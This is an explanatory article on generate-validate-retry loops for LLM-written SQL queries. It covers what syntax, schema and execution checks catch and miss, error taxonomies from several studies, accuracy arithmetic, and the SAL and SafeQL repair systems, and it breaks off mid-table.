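# Generate-validate-retry loops for LLM-written database queries: what syntax and schema checks catch and what they miss

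## How the loop works and what each check can see

A text-to-SQL system turns a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language of relational databases, which store data in tables. To write the query, the system uses the question and the database's schema, which lists the tables, their columns, the data type of each column and the keys that link one table to another. The database then runs the query. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) traces the field from hand-written rules and templates, through neural networks trained for the task, to today's large language models. These systems let people who cannot write SQL get information such as a sales figure from a database, but those people usually cannot read SQL either, so they cannot tell when a query is wrong by reading it.

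The database refuses to run some of the incorrect queries that models write, and returns an error message. A generate-validate-retry loop gives that message to the model and asks it to try again. The design is common enough that Dave and colleagues include one round of repair in their outline of a canonical text-to-SQL pipeline. But a query that runs can still be wrong, so the number of queries a loop gets running is a poor guide to the number it gets right.

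### The steps

1. **Prompt.** The system assembles a prompt from the question, the schema (or the part of it that looks relevant) and often a few worked examples.
2. **Query.** The model writes a SQL query.
3. **Syntax check.** A parser tests whether the text is well-formed SQL in the database's dialect. Every database product has its own dialect, and they differ in function names, quoting rules and much else.
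4. **Schema check.** A second test asks whether every table and column named in the query exists and sits where it belongs.
5. **Execution check.** The system runs the query and treats an error message, a timeout or, in some systems, an empty result as failure.
6. **Retry.** If a check fails, the system sends the failed query and the error message back to the model. The model writes a new query, which goes back to step 3.
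7. **Limit.** After a fixed number of rounds the system gives up, and either returns its last query or reports a failure.

Plenty of systems merge steps 3 to 5 by simply running the query and waiting for a complaint. Lee and Kim (2026), in *SafeQL*, write this version as a recurrence. If the database reports an error ε(qᵢ) on the query qᵢ, the next prompt is

pᵢ₊₁ = (pᵢ, qᵢ, ε(qᵢ)),

which is the old prompt plus the failed query plus its error message, and the model writes qᵢ₊₁ from that. The loop stops at the first query that runs. Nothing guarantees that there will be one, because the model writes the whole query afresh each time and can bring back an old mistake while mending the latest.

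Systems therefore limit the number of rounds, and the limit varies. Dave and colleagues outline a pipeline that allows one repair. The system in *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026), built for Oracle databases, allows up to three: two for bad column references, which it finds without running the query, and one after execution. *Reflect-SQL* (Jain and Shrivastava, 2026) repeats the syntax step until the query passes or the number of rounds reaches a preset maximum.

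Systems also differ in how they handle failures. *SIRIUS-SQL* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) generates up to 32 candidate queries for each question, so it can discard any that fail the syntax or schema check and repair only those that reach the database. *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026) describes a loop that sorts failures into more than 15 types. An unknown table or column triggers a search for more of the schema, on the assumption that the prompt left out the table the model needed. Other errors get a short repair instruction, and the model receives the history of its failed attempts so that it does not repeat one.

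### A worked example

Take an invented shop with two tables, `customers` and `orders`.

| customer_id | name | state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | TX |
| 2 | Ben | TX |
| 3 | Chloe | TX |
| 4 | Dev | CA |

| order_id | customer_id | order_date |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 2026-11-03 |
| 102 | 1 | 2026-11-12 |
| 103 | 1 | 2026-11-27 |
| 104 | 2 | 2026-11-09 |
| 105 | 2 | 2026-10-30 |
| 106 | 4 | 2026-11-21 |

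It is early December 2026, and the shop's manager asks, "How many customers in Texas ordered last month?" The right answer is 2, Ana and Ben. Chloe has never ordered anything, and Dev lives in California.

Suppose the model drops a closing parenthesis:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT c.customer_id
FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE c.state = 'TX'
  AND o.order_date >= '2026-11-01' AND o.order_date < '2026-12-01';
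```

The parser reaches `FROM` before the parenthesis is closed and reports a syntax error at that word. The system sends the error message back to the model, the model adds the closing parenthesis, and the query returns 2.

Or suppose the parentheses are fine and the model invents a column:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT c.customer_id)
FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
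WHERE c.region = 'TX'
  AND o.order_date >= '2026-11-01' AND o.order_date < '2026-12-01';
```

This query passes the syntax check but fails the schema check, because `customers` has no column named `region`. On the retry, the model will probably replace `region` with `state` and get 2. Two other rewrites would also remove the error. If the model deletes the condition, the query counts Ana, Ben and Dev and returns 3. If it writes `c.state = 'Texas'`, no row matches and the query returns 0. The loop accepts all three rewrites because they all run. A retry can therefore replace a reported error with a silent one, meaning a query that runs but returns a wrong answer. The error message alone often doesn't show which repair is right. In an example from Lee and Kim, a query looks for a column of post texts in a table of users. The unknown-column error could equally mean that the column name is wrong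 or that the query is missing a join to the table of posts.

Now suppose the model counts the wrong thing:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE c.state = 'TX'
  AND o.order_date >= '2026-11-01' AND o.order_date < '2026-12-01';
```

The join produces one row per order. Orders 101, 102 and 103 (Ana) and 104 (Ben) pass the filter, and `COUNT(*)` returns 4. The syntax is valid, the columns exist, and the query quickly produces a single plausible-looking number, so the loop returns 4 to the manager. The shop has only three customers in Texas, which means 4 cannot be the answer, but no step in the loop compares the two numbers.

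### The inputs of each check

| Check | Inputs | Missing parenthesis | Invented column | Orders counted for customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | text of the query | fails | passes | passes |
| Schema | text and schema | not reached | fails | passes |
| Execution | text, schema and data | not reached | not reached | passes, returns 4 |

The split between text and schema checks follows how databases process queries. According to *The Parser Stage* in the PostgreSQL manual, the parser applies fixed rules about the structure of SQL without looking anything up in the system catalogs, the internal tables that record which tables and columns the database has. Only the next stage, the transformation process, works out which tables, functions and operators the query refers to. A system can get the benefit of both stages by using `EXPLAIN`, which makes the database plan a query without executing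 it.

Luo and colleagues do roughly this. Their syntax check is cruder than a parser. It checks for a legal first word, a `FROM` where one is required, balanced quotes and parentheses, and a few comma errors. Their schema check extracts the table names, then relies on `EXPLAIN` to expose missing or ambiguous columns. The system runs the queries that pass both checks and classifies each outcome as clean, runtime error, timeout or empty, where empty means the query ran but returned zero rows.

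The data lets the execution check catch some additional mistakes, though fewer than one might expect. If the manager had asked for the names of Texan customers and the model had written `c.state = 'Texas'`, the query would have returned zero rows, and a system that treats an empty result as failure would have caught the mistake. A count query with the same mistake returns one row containing 0, which passes the check because the result isn't empty.

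None of the checks takes the question as an input, a limitation that better engineering cannot fix. If a colleague of the manager asked, "How many orders came from Texas last month?", the `COUNT(*)` query would be correct. The query text, schema and data are the same for both people, so each check must give the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them.

Stanford CS145's course page *LLMs and SQL* gives two valid queries for the request "Users who don't listen to Taylor Swift". One joins users to their songs and removes the Taylor Swift rows. It returns 4 users, because her listeners stay in if they have also played other artists. The other excludes anyone who has ever played her, and returns 1. Both queries run, so choosing between them requires knowing what the request meant, and here the English is slightly ambiguous. Chen, Song and Li (2026) make the same distinction from the practitioner's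 side in *TAHOE*. The database engine can verify errors that make it reject a query, but detecting a query that runs and fetches the wrong data takes a known correct answer or a person. The post-execution retry in *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* also relies on a known answer when run on a benchmark, where its feedback to the model can include the number of rows the correct query returns. In live use that number isn't available, so the system falls back on rules of thumb about whether a result looks plausible.

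Unlike the checks, the retry uses the question. The typical retry prompt that Lee and Kim print contains the question, the schema, the failed query and the error message, so a model fixing a column name can also notice that its query counts the wrong thing. But the model gets this chance only when the query has failed a check for some other reason.

The word "semantic" has several meanings in this literature. PostgreSQL's manual uses it for looking up names, while Chen and colleagues use it for any query that runs and returns wrong data. In the narrower sense, a semantic error is one that can be recognised only by comparing the query with the question, such as counting orders when the question asks for the number of customers. Writing `'Texas'` where the column holds two-letter codes is also a silent error, but a program could catch it from the query text and the data alone, by checking whether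 any row contains that value.

### Execution accuracy

To test whether a loop helps, researchers usually measure execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the generated query returns the same result on the test database as the reference query, which is the benchmark's own answer. Two queries can be written very differently and still return the same rows, so a correct query doesn't have to look like the reference. But a wrong query can also return the right result by coincidence. If the shop's table lacked orders 102 and 103, counting orders would give 2, the same as counting customers, and the wrong query would score as correct. Dave and colleagues warn that such coincidences are most likely on small databases. A stricter measure, test-suite accuracy, reduces them by requiring the two queries to agree on several databases that have the same schema but different rows. Execution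 accuracy can also mark a correct query as wrong when the reference query is itself wrong.

Most of the studies use two public benchmarks, Spider and BIRD. Spider has 10,181 questions over 200 databases. BIRD has 12,751 question-query pairs over 95 databases totaling 33.4 gigabytes, and its paper, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, describes values left in their original and often "dirty" format. BIRD is harder. SIRIUS-SQL scores 91.20% on Spider's test questions and 75.88% on the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set. Dave and colleagues report that the best published result on BIRD's separate test set is 81.67%. BIRD lists a human baseline of 92.96%, set by data engineers and database students.

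### What a retry can add

Let A be accuracy before any retry. The checks flag some queries, and only those go back to the model; the rest reach the user unchanged. Four further quantities settle the outcome:

- d, the share of wrong queries that the checks flag;
- r, the share of those that the retry fixes;
- f, the share of right queries that the checks flag;
- b, the share of those that the retry breaks.

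Then

new accuracy = A + (1 − A)·d·r − A·f·b.

The middle term is the accuracy the loop gains, and the last term is the accuracy it loses. For illustration, if A = 0.60, d = 0.10, r = 0.6, f = 0.01 and b = 0.2, the model answers 6,000 of 10,000 questions correctly and 4,000 wrongly. The checks flag 400 of the wrong queries, and the retry fixes 240. They also flag 60 of the right ones, and the retry breaks 12. The result is 6,228 right answers, an accuracy of 0.6228. On BIRD's development set, the same rates would yield about 35 more right answers. The loop adds few model calls, since only 460 of the 10,000 queries go back to the model.

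If the retry is perfect, it fixes every flagged wrong query and breaks nothing. With r = 1 and b = 0, the formula becomes A + (1 − A)·d, which here is 0.64. No loop with these checks can exceed that, because 3,600 of the 4,000 wrong queries never trigger a retry. A stronger model for the retry, clearer error messages or more rounds can raise r and bring accuracy closer to this ceiling. Accuracy can pass 0.64 if d rises. For example, if a better check flagged 20% of the wrong queries instead of 10%, with all else unchanged, the same middling retry would reach 0.6468.

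The loss term is small in this example, and with some checks it is zero. A query that the database refuses to run has no result, so it cannot have been right, and a loop that reacts only to the engine's own errors has f = 0. Softer signals, such as a timeout on a slow query, a hand-written rule that misfires, or an empty result, can flag correct queries. In the invented shop, for example, no Californian customers ordered in October, so a correct query for those customers returns no rows. A loop that treats this as failure will tell the model that its query found nothing, and the model may well loosen a condition until the query returns rows. Lee and Kim follow the benchmark convention of counting empty results as errors, but concede that in practice they are not always wrong.

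A mis-repair turns a correct query into a wrong one, and the risk grows with the number of correct queries a system sends back. Some systems skip the checks and ask the model to rewrite everything, which sets both d and f to 1. This removes the ceiling but exposes every correct query to mis-repair. If the model breaks 5% of the correct queries it rewrites, a system with A = 0.60 loses 3 points and has to fix at least 7.5% of the wrong queries to break even. At A = 0.90, it has to fix at least 45%. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (2025) reports one repair method that left more wrong queries than it started with.

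## What was wrong with 4,602 failed queries

The 10% detection rate in the last example is invented. Measuring a real one requires reading many wrong queries and judging whether a check could have caught each mistake. Jiawei Shen, Chengcheng Wan and colleagues did most of that work for *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, whose journal version came out in July 2026. They sorted 4,602 failed queries by hand into 27 types of error, which took about 840 person-hours.

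The queries came from four published systems: MAC-SQL, DIN-SQL, CHESS and DEA-SQL. Each prompts a general-purpose model with the schema and usually some worked examples, without further training. The models were the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, both very old by now. The questions were the development sets of BIRD (1,534) and Spider (1,034), and every query ran in SQLite, a small database engine that runs inside other programs. DEA-SQL has no version for BIRD, and DIN-SQL and CHESS ran only with GPT-3.5, because CHESS alone would have cost more than $2,500 on BIRD with GPT-4o. That left ten runs, four of them on BIRD, and 12,340 queries. The team studied the queries as first written, before any repair step, so these are the errors a loop would have to handle.

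Three of the researchers began with the 2,460 wrong queries that GPT-3.5 had produced on BIRD. They drew 100 at a time, labelled them independently, discussed their labels until they agreed, and revised the list of error types as they went. Each label names an edit that would move the query towards the right answer, such as swapping one operator for another. A query that needs several edits gets several labels, so the study counts errors rather than queries. Its error shares leave out 1,905 queries for which the benchmark's verdict was unreliable.

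Here are the counts for the four BIRD runs together, in the order in which a check could notice the errors.

| Category | What it takes to notice the error | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | the database's error message | 62 | 2.4% |
| Schema | the database's error message | 197 | 7.5% |
| Logic | the query, sometimes with the data | 72 | 2.7% |
| Convention | the query, the schema and the data | 351 | 13.4% |
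| Semantic | the question | 946 | 36.1% |
| Unclassified or miscellaneous | unknown | 992 | 37.9% |
| All | | 2,620 | |

Shen and colleagues stress that 26.0% of the errors on BIRD (682 of 2,620) and 25.8% of those on Spider can be detected without knowing the question. An ordinary loop catches far fewer of them, because the database returns an error message only for syntax and schema errors. On BIRD, those account for 259 errors (9.9%). The other 423 of the 682 produce no error message.

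### Errors that the database reports

Calls to functions that SQLite lacks account for 27 of the 62 syntax errors on BIRD. CHESS, for example, called `YEAR(x)` to get the year from a date, even though the prompt had named SQLite. MySQL has that function, but SQLite needs `STRFTIME('%Y', x)`. Another missing function was `DIVIDE(a, b)`, which SQL writes as `a / b`. The rest include unbalanced parentheses, clauses in the wrong order, and missing quotes around names such as `order`, a BIRD table whose name is a reserved word in SQL.

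Calling `YEAR(x)` a "syntax" error is slightly odd, because a call to an unknown function is well-formed SQL. A plain parser would accept it, and the error would appear only when the engine looked up the function. A system that relies on a parser would therefore miss over 40% of these errors until it ran the query.

On BIRD, schema errors cause 76.1% of the execution failures and syntax errors 23.9%. Over both benchmarks together, the split is 81.2% to 18.8%. In most of the schema errors on BIRD (144 of 197), the query uses a column with the wrong table. In the shop example, `o.state` would be such an error, since `state` belongs to `customers`. The remaining schema errors are names that exist nowhere, column names that two tables share and the query uses without specifying the table, and original table names used after the table has been given an alias.

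The mix of error types depends a good deal on how each system builds its prompt. With GPT-3.5 on BIRD, MAC-SQL made 70 wrong-table errors and CHESS made 22, while only CHESS wrote queries that failed to use the aliases they had defined. Errors that stop a query from running make up a similar share of each system's total, though, at 12.2% for MAC-SQL, 11.0% for DIN-SQL and 10.2% for CHESS.

### Missing columns that pass

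One would expect at least the schema errors to be safe from going unnoticed. Some of them run anyway. Take the shop again, and suppose that the model invents the column `region` as before, but this time writes it in double quotes and without the table's alias:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT c.customer_id)
FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE "region" = 'TX'
  AND o.order_date >= '2026-11-01' AND o.order_date < '2026-12-01';
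```

In standard SQL, double quotes mark a name and single quotes mark a piece of text. According to SQLite's page on its quirks, SQLite treats a name in double quotes as text when it matches nothing in the database. So this query compares the word "region" with the word "TX". They differ on every row, so the query returns 0 and the manager hears that nobody in Texas ordered anything.

SQLite's developers added this behaviour to stay compatible with an early version of MySQL. They now call it a "misfeature" but keep it because many applications depend on it. Programs that embed SQLite have been able to turn it off since July 2019, and the command-line tool has had it off by default since February 2023. A developer who pastes the query into the command-line tool can therefore get an error message while the application keeps returning 0.

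A nested query gives a missing column another way through. Suppose the model decides to look up who ordered in November with a query inside the query:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers
WHERE state = 'TX'
  AND name IN (SELECT name FROM orders
               WHERE order_date >= '2026-11-01' AND order_date < '2026-12-01');
```

The `orders` table has no column `name`, so SQL looks in the outer query, where `customers` does have one. The inner query therefore returns each customer's own name, so Ana, Ben and Chloe all match and the answer is 3, even though Chloe has never ordered anything.

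Shen and colleagues found this in a MAC-SQL query on BIRD's banking database. Its subquery used `disp_id` from the `client` table, which has no such column, so SQLite took `disp_id` from the `card` table in the outer query, and the condition was true for every row. Other databases, including PostgreSQL, look names up the same way, though the paper describes this as SQLite misreading the query. Moving to a stricter engine would therefore fix the double-quote problem but not this one. A schema check could still catch it by requiring a table name on every column, since `orders.name` fails in every database if `orders` has no `name` column. Usually the outer query lacks the missing column too, and the database reports an error.

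SQLite also runs some queries that most engines reject, such as one that selects an ordinary column beside a total without grouping by that column. Unless the query computes a maximum or minimum, SQLite takes the column's value from an arbitrary row. Most public evidence about retry loops comes from SQLite, so it somewhat understates how much error messages from a stricter database would reveal.

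### Errors that show without the question, in queries that run

A question in BIRD asks for the Italian name of the trading card set that contains "Ancestor's Chosen". MAC-SQL with GPT-4o wrote an inner query to find the set's code and compared the result using `=`. The card appears in two sets, 10E and JUD, but SQLite compared against only the first value and silently dropped the other set. The query should have used `IN`, which accepts a list. PostgreSQL would have stopped with an error.

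Shen and colleagues call this a logic error, and it is the most common of the three types they found. Another is division between two whole numbers, which SQLite rounds down, so a ratio of 1.416 comes out as 1. The last is sorting a column in ascending order when some of its entries are empty. SQLite puts the empty entries first, so a query for the lowest value returns an empty entry instead. All three leave a pattern that a program can look for, but together they make up only 2.1% of the errors on both benchmarks.

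Convention errors matter more. A user asks for the release date and legal play format of the oldest card of "mythic" rarity, and DIN-SQL filters on the status `'legal'`. The column's values are capitalized (`'Legal'`, `'Banned'` and `'Restricted'`), so the query returns nothing. About 70% of convention errors are searches like this one, for a value that the column cannot contain. The others include joins on columns that merely share a name, such as the `id` of a card and the `id` of a set, and comparisons on the wrong kind of data. In one case the query looked for the fastest lap in a column of speeds stored as text, where "91.610" ranks above "257.320" because 9 comes after 2.

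CHESS made 58 unrelated-column errors on BIRD with GPT-3.5, while MAC-SQL made 6. CHESS's prompt builder was dropping the foreign keys, the part of the schema that records which columns link which tables, so the model had to guess the links. CHESS's developers confirmed the bug and patched it. The error counts in a taxonomy like this one therefore partly reflect the software around the model.

Checking `'legal'` requires the list of values in the column, which a plain schema check doesn't read. Ren, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Constraints in Natural Language to SQL Translation*, wrote 13 checks of this sort, which run against the full database and don't need the user's question. They flag, for example, a condition that no row satisfies, a join between columns with no values in common, and empty entries in a column the query sorts by. In their example from BIRD's Formula 1 database,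 a query searches for "di Resta" among the drivers' reference codes, although the name is in the surname column. The inner query finds nothing and returns an empty value, the outer query compares a number with that value, and SQLite returns an empty answer without an error. Building the prompt with these checks takes about a second per query on BIRD and around ten on a much larger scientific benchmark. Because a correct query can break any of these rules, Ren and colleagues treat a violation only as a hint and let the model decide whether to change anything.

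### Errors that need the question

When asked "Whose post has the highest popularity?", one system selected `MAX(ViewCount)`, which returns the number of views instead of the name the user wanted. The query is valid, and the schema and data contain no errors.

Wrong output columns like this are the largest group of semantic errors on BIRD, at 383 of 946, and include ratios with the wrong numerator or denominator. Wrong tables account for another 212 and wrong conditions for 205. The mistake from the shop example, counting orders when the manager asked about customers, is a separate type called "wrong COUNT object", with 43 cases. In the BIRD example, the question is how many molecules have a triple bond, and the query counts rows instead of distinct molecules.

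Some semantic errors are noticeable because a wrong condition often filters out every row, but the model can't tell from the empty result which condition to change.

More than a third of the errors fit none of the 27 types. For most of these, Shen and colleagues could find no sequence of edits that would correct the query, and wrote that it needed a complete rewrite. On Spider, the easier benchmark, the unclassified and miscellaneous errors are a majority (585 of 1,035). These errors are the main weakness of the study, because a query that is wrong throughout might also name a column that doesn't exist, and its label would not record that.

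### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o

MAC-SQL is the only one of the four systems that ran on BIRD with both models. Its errors divide up like this:

| MAC-SQL on BIRD | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the query running (syntax, schema) | 96 (12.2%) | 17 (3.8%) |
| Leaves a pattern in the query, schema or data (logic, convention) | 96 (12.2%) | 60 (13.4%) |
| Needs the question (semantic) | 304 (38.7%) | 156 (34.8%) |
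| Unclassified or miscellaneous | 290 (36.9%) | 215 (48.0%) |
| All errors | 786 | 448 |

The better model made 43% fewer errors overall and 82% fewer of the kind that the database reports. Errors in choosing tables fell from 87 to 10, but wrong output columns fell only from 115 to 84, and the use of `=` in place of `IN` rose from 15 to 22.

The 17 errors affect at most 17 of the 1,534 queries, so a retry loop that fixed all of them would raise accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points. With GPT-3.5, the limit would be 6.3 points.

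Those limits are too low because of the queries that needed a complete rewrite. Later in the same study, Shen and colleagues ran their own program, MapleDoctor, over the same queries, excluding those where the benchmark's reference query was wrong. It counted every error the database reported, whether or not fixing it would lead to the right answer. It found 269 such errors among 690 wrong queries with GPT-3.5 and 57 among 502 with GPT-4o, for detection rates of at most 39% and 11%. The invented 10% is therefore about right for GPT-4o. A perfect retry could then add at most 17.5 points for GPT-3.5 and 3.7 points for GPT-4o. In practice a retry would do much worse with the extra queries, since many of them probably need more than the repair the error message points to.

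The errors a plain loop can detect fell by about 80% by either way of counting. On this benchmark and engine, the checks therefore seem less useful with a better model.

It is harder to say how far this result generalizes. The pattern is the same on Spider, where MAC-SQL went from 24 errors that stop the query to none, and DEA-SQL went from 23 to 1. But Spider's questions are easier, the tests use the same two models from one company, and all the queries run on SQLite, which is lenient. Another system might have a prompt that causes schema errors with any model. Small changes in the rarer error types, like the rise from 15 to 22, could come from how the prompt is worded. Nearly half of GPT-4o's errors also have no usable label, so nobody knows how many of them a better check could find.

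### Newer models and other databases

*SQLBench* (2024) also found that stronger models make fewer errors that stop a query and relatively more that return a wrong result. *UniQL* (Gao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) translated the BIRD benchmark into 16 SQL dialects and gave a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, one attempt at each of the same 1,534 questions. On SQLite, the model got 616 wrong, and only 4 of these were syntax or function errors.

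A further 176 were "schema/reference" errors, a much broader label than the one Shen and colleagues use. It includes bad joins and columns that exist but are the wrong ones. One query, for example, took a school's funding type from the table of schools, while the reference query takes it from the table of school-meal data. SQLite would therefore have reported somewhere between 0.65% and 29% of the failures. The remaining failures were mostly wrong values and filters (281) and wrong query structure (152).

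A hand audit from November 2026 points to the low end of that range. In *GRIPS*, Mitra, Tao and colleagues (2026) checked 153 wrong answers that a simple one-prompt system gave to 276 BIRD questions. In 99, the query linked the question to the wrong column, value, filter or join. In 49, it used the right material incorrectly. Only 5 were invalid, empty or malformed. The study used GPT-5-nano and Llama-3.3-70B, neither of which was a top model even when new. Each failure got one label, for where the error first arose, so the 99 may include queries with a missing column.

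Company data is harder still. *EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from real business questions, 96% of which depend on internal rules that appear in neither the question nor the schema, such as how the firm defines a metric or a fiscal year. Error messages don't supply these rules either. The best of the eight systems tested was Claude Code, an agent that can run its queries and revise them. It answered 6.8% of the questions correctly from the question and schema alone, and 15.9% when it also had the company documents that explain the rules.

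Some answers marked wrong for the most accurate models are not clearly wrong. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) includes a hand review of 64 answers from a strong model that were still marked wrong on corrected versions of BIRD. For each one, the reviewers checked whether the model was wrong or the question allowed a second reasonable reading.

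All these results come from SQLite or from questions much like BIRD's, but the choice of database matters more than the choice between recent models. Here are Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures on the same questions and data in six of the dialects that Gao and colleagues tested.

| Dialect | Wrong answers out of 1,534 | Syntax or function errors | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 616 | 4 | 0.65% |
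| PostgreSQL | 691 | 14 | 2.03% |
| MySQL | 636 | 31 | 4.87% |
| Oracle | 556 | 55 | 9.89% |
| Druid | 922 | 520 | 56.40% |
| Teradata | 955 | 548 | 57.38% |

Gao and colleagues suspect that the models saw less Druid and Teradata code in training, and that these two systems have more peculiar functions and type rules. Oracle's dialect is hard to translate into, yet the model did better on Oracle than on SQLite, probably because it had so much public Oracle SQL to learn from. On Teradata, a syntax check would give the loop an error to repair in more than half of the wrong queries, before any check of column names. Many of those queries would still be wrong after the syntax was fixed, since the same model gets 616 of these questions wrong in a dialect it writes almost without syntax errors.

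## Checking names and dialect before and after the query runs

Most of the execution failures that Shen and colleagues counted on BIRD came from wrong table and column names. A schema check can often catch these before the query runs and show the model which name is wrong and which names exist. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* describes a system that does this for Oracle and gives the number of queries each stage repaired.

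### The stages of an Oracle check

When the SAL server starts, it reads the name of every table and column from Oracle's catalog. For each question, it picks likely relevant tables by matching words in the question against a list of keywords for each table, then adds the tables that usually join to them. The prompt includes the exact column names of these tables.

1. A static check, which takes less than a millisecond, reads the text of the query without running it. It works out which table each alias stands for and looks up every reference of the form `o.order_date` in the column list.
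2. If the only fault is a missing prefix, the program adds the prefix without calling the model. The test database puts table initials in its column names, as in `O_ORDERDATE`, and models tend to write `O.ORDERDATE`.
3. Any other bad reference goes back to the model, together with the valid columns of the table concerned. The system allows two of these structural retries.
4. Oracle runs the query. If it reports an error, or the result looks wrong, the model gets one more try.

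The static check uses two text patterns instead of a full SQL parser, so it skips any alias that stands for a subquery and any column written without an alias. Because of the second gap, the nested query that took `name` from the wrong table in the shop would pass. The check can also reject a correct query, for example when a nested query reuses an alias for a different table. In the automatic rewrite, `o.date` fits either column if a table has both an `order_date` and a `ship_date`, and the rule doesn't determine which one to use.

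The developers wrote 500 test questions about TPC-H, a standard test database with eight tables of data on customers, orders and suppliers. Of these questions, 100 were simple, 100 medium and 300 complex. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the queries, and the developers scored the answers by execution accuracy.

| Outcome | Queries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the first attempt | 276 | 55.2% |
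| Right after the automatic rewrite | 22 | 4.4% |
| Right after a structural retry | 15 | 3.0% |
| Right after the retry that follows execution | 0 | 0.0% |
| Runs, wrong result | 174 | 34.8% |
| Oracle still reports an error | 13 | 2.6% |

The rewrite and the structural retries fixed 37 queries and raised accuracy from 55.2% to 62.6%. Of the 224 wrong first attempts, the checks caught at least 50 (the 37 that were fixed and the 13 that Oracle still rejected). In the first section's formula, the detection rate d is therefore at least 22% and the repair rate r is at most 74%. r could be lower, because some of the 174 silent errors may have failed a check first and then been changed into queries that ran but were still wrong.

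A second comparison makes the gain look smaller. The developers also tried a single prompt with a hand-written description of the whole schema. It got 310 questions right and SAL got 313, a difference too small to favor SAL on accuracy, given a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. SAL's own prompt got only 276 right at the first attempt, so the checks may mostly have repaired errors that a fuller prompt would have prevented. The hand-written description takes work to maintain, which is a fair reason to prefer SAL. The paper's largest gain, from 2.2% to 62.6%, is over a model that had never seen the schema and had to guess the column names.

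The result also comes from one schema, one model and one run. The same team wrote both the questions and the keyword lists, and the developers rate this overlap as a serious threat to the findings.

### The retry after execution

In the experiments, the last stage can use the reference query's result, but in live use it has only three rules of thumb. The system flags totals that are implausibly large or small for the size of the tables, columns that return text where a number belongs, and results in which more than half of the entries are empty.

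The help from the reference query did not inflate the reported accuracy, because the stage corrected none of the 174 silent errors.

This result is strange, because a model that is told its answer is wrong, and how many rows the right one has, should fix a few of 174 queries by luck. The retry may never have run. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* describes a test program that sends the server only the question, waits for the final query, then runs it and compares the results. No step in that description reports a mismatch back to the server. If the retry did run, GPT-4o-mini could not use even very generous feedback. Otherwise, the experiment gives no information about this stage.

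Either way, the 62.6% does not depend on the reference queries. The first three stages need only the list of columns, so a live system could reproduce their 7.4 points on a similar schema. The three plausibility rules have no reported results. They would probably miss most of the 174 errors, since the developers estimate that 60% to 70% of those grouped or totalled the data at the wrong level, and such a query usually returns numbers of the right type and a believable size. The rules can also flag a correct query, such as one whose answer is mostly empty entries.

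Complex questions accounted for 178 of the 187 failures. Accuracy was 40.7% on complex questions, 95% on medium ones and 96% on simple ones. It is hard to say how much time the checks take because the published times contradict each other. In one table, 95% of questions took at most 6.3 seconds, but in another, the median was 8.3 seconds for complex questions, which make up 60% of the test.

### Searching for a correction

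SAL's structural retry still requires the model to rewrite the whole query. SafeQL, which Lee and Kim built into PostgreSQL, makes most repairs without the model. When a query fails, SafeQL changes the faulty part and runs the result, repeating this until a query works.

It recognizes four kinds of execution error: an unknown table, an unknown column, an unknown function or operator, and an empty result. PostgreSQL chooses a function by its name and argument types, so summing a text column counts as an unknown function, even though `sum` exists and the actual mistake is the choice of column.

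Many of these errors show that something is wrong without suggesting a repair. If a query written for SQLite calls `strftime`, PostgreSQL rejects the function but doesn't name its equivalent. If a query searches for `'leo'` and the table has `'Leo'`, the database returns an empty result with no message. A model that has to guess at a repair may make the same guess twice, so SafeQL searches for one instead.

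1. The system runs the query. If it fails, PostgreSQL's own analyzer locates the faulty part in the parsed query, which is more reliable than looking for a name in the text of an error message.
2. The type of error determines which changes are allowed. For an unknown column, the system may substitute another column, substitute another table, or join a further table. For an empty result, it may replace a value in a condition.
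3. The system discards changes that would produce a type error. It then keeps only the few replacements whose names are closest in meaning to the original, judged by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to words so that similar words get similar numbers.
4. Each remaining candidate gets a distance from the model's first query q:

   δ(q, q′) = α · d_struct(q, q′) + (1 − α) · d_embed(q, q′).

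The first term measures how much the structure of the query has changed, and the second adds up how far each new name is from the one it replaced. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and values of 0.3 to 0.4 gave the best accuracy. The system runs the closest candidate, and the search ends if it returns rows. If the candidate fails, the system adds its possible corrections to the queue and takes the closest candidate from the whole queue. After 100 steps without success, the model writes a new query and the search restarts from it.

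In the shop example, the system would have only `name` and `state` in the `customers` table as candidates to replace the invented column `region`. It would drop `customer_id` because a number can't equal `'TX'`. The embedding of "region" should be nearer to that of "state", which gives the right answer. If `name` were nearer, the query would return a single row with a count of 0, and the search would accept it.

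SafeQL doesn't use the user's question until step 6. The search relies on the first query being nearly right and looks for the nearest version that runs. This is riskiest when the query returns no rows. If a correct query for the names of the shop's Californian customers in October returned nothing, SafeQL would try other values, and changing `'CA'` to `'TX'` would return Ben. Lee and Kim let users switch off repair for each error type separately, and on a live database it would be sensible to switch off repair of empty results.

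For the main test, Lee and Kim moved BIRD's development questions to PostgreSQL and used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They compared SafeQL with the repair steps of five published systems, all of which ask the model to rewrite the query. The results for two of them follow, using first queries generated by DAIL-SQL.

| Repair method | Accuracy | Execution errors removed | Extra tokens | Extra time |
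|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | | | |
| CHESS (error message and worked examples) | 62.6% | 69.1% | 6.7 million | 3,295 s |
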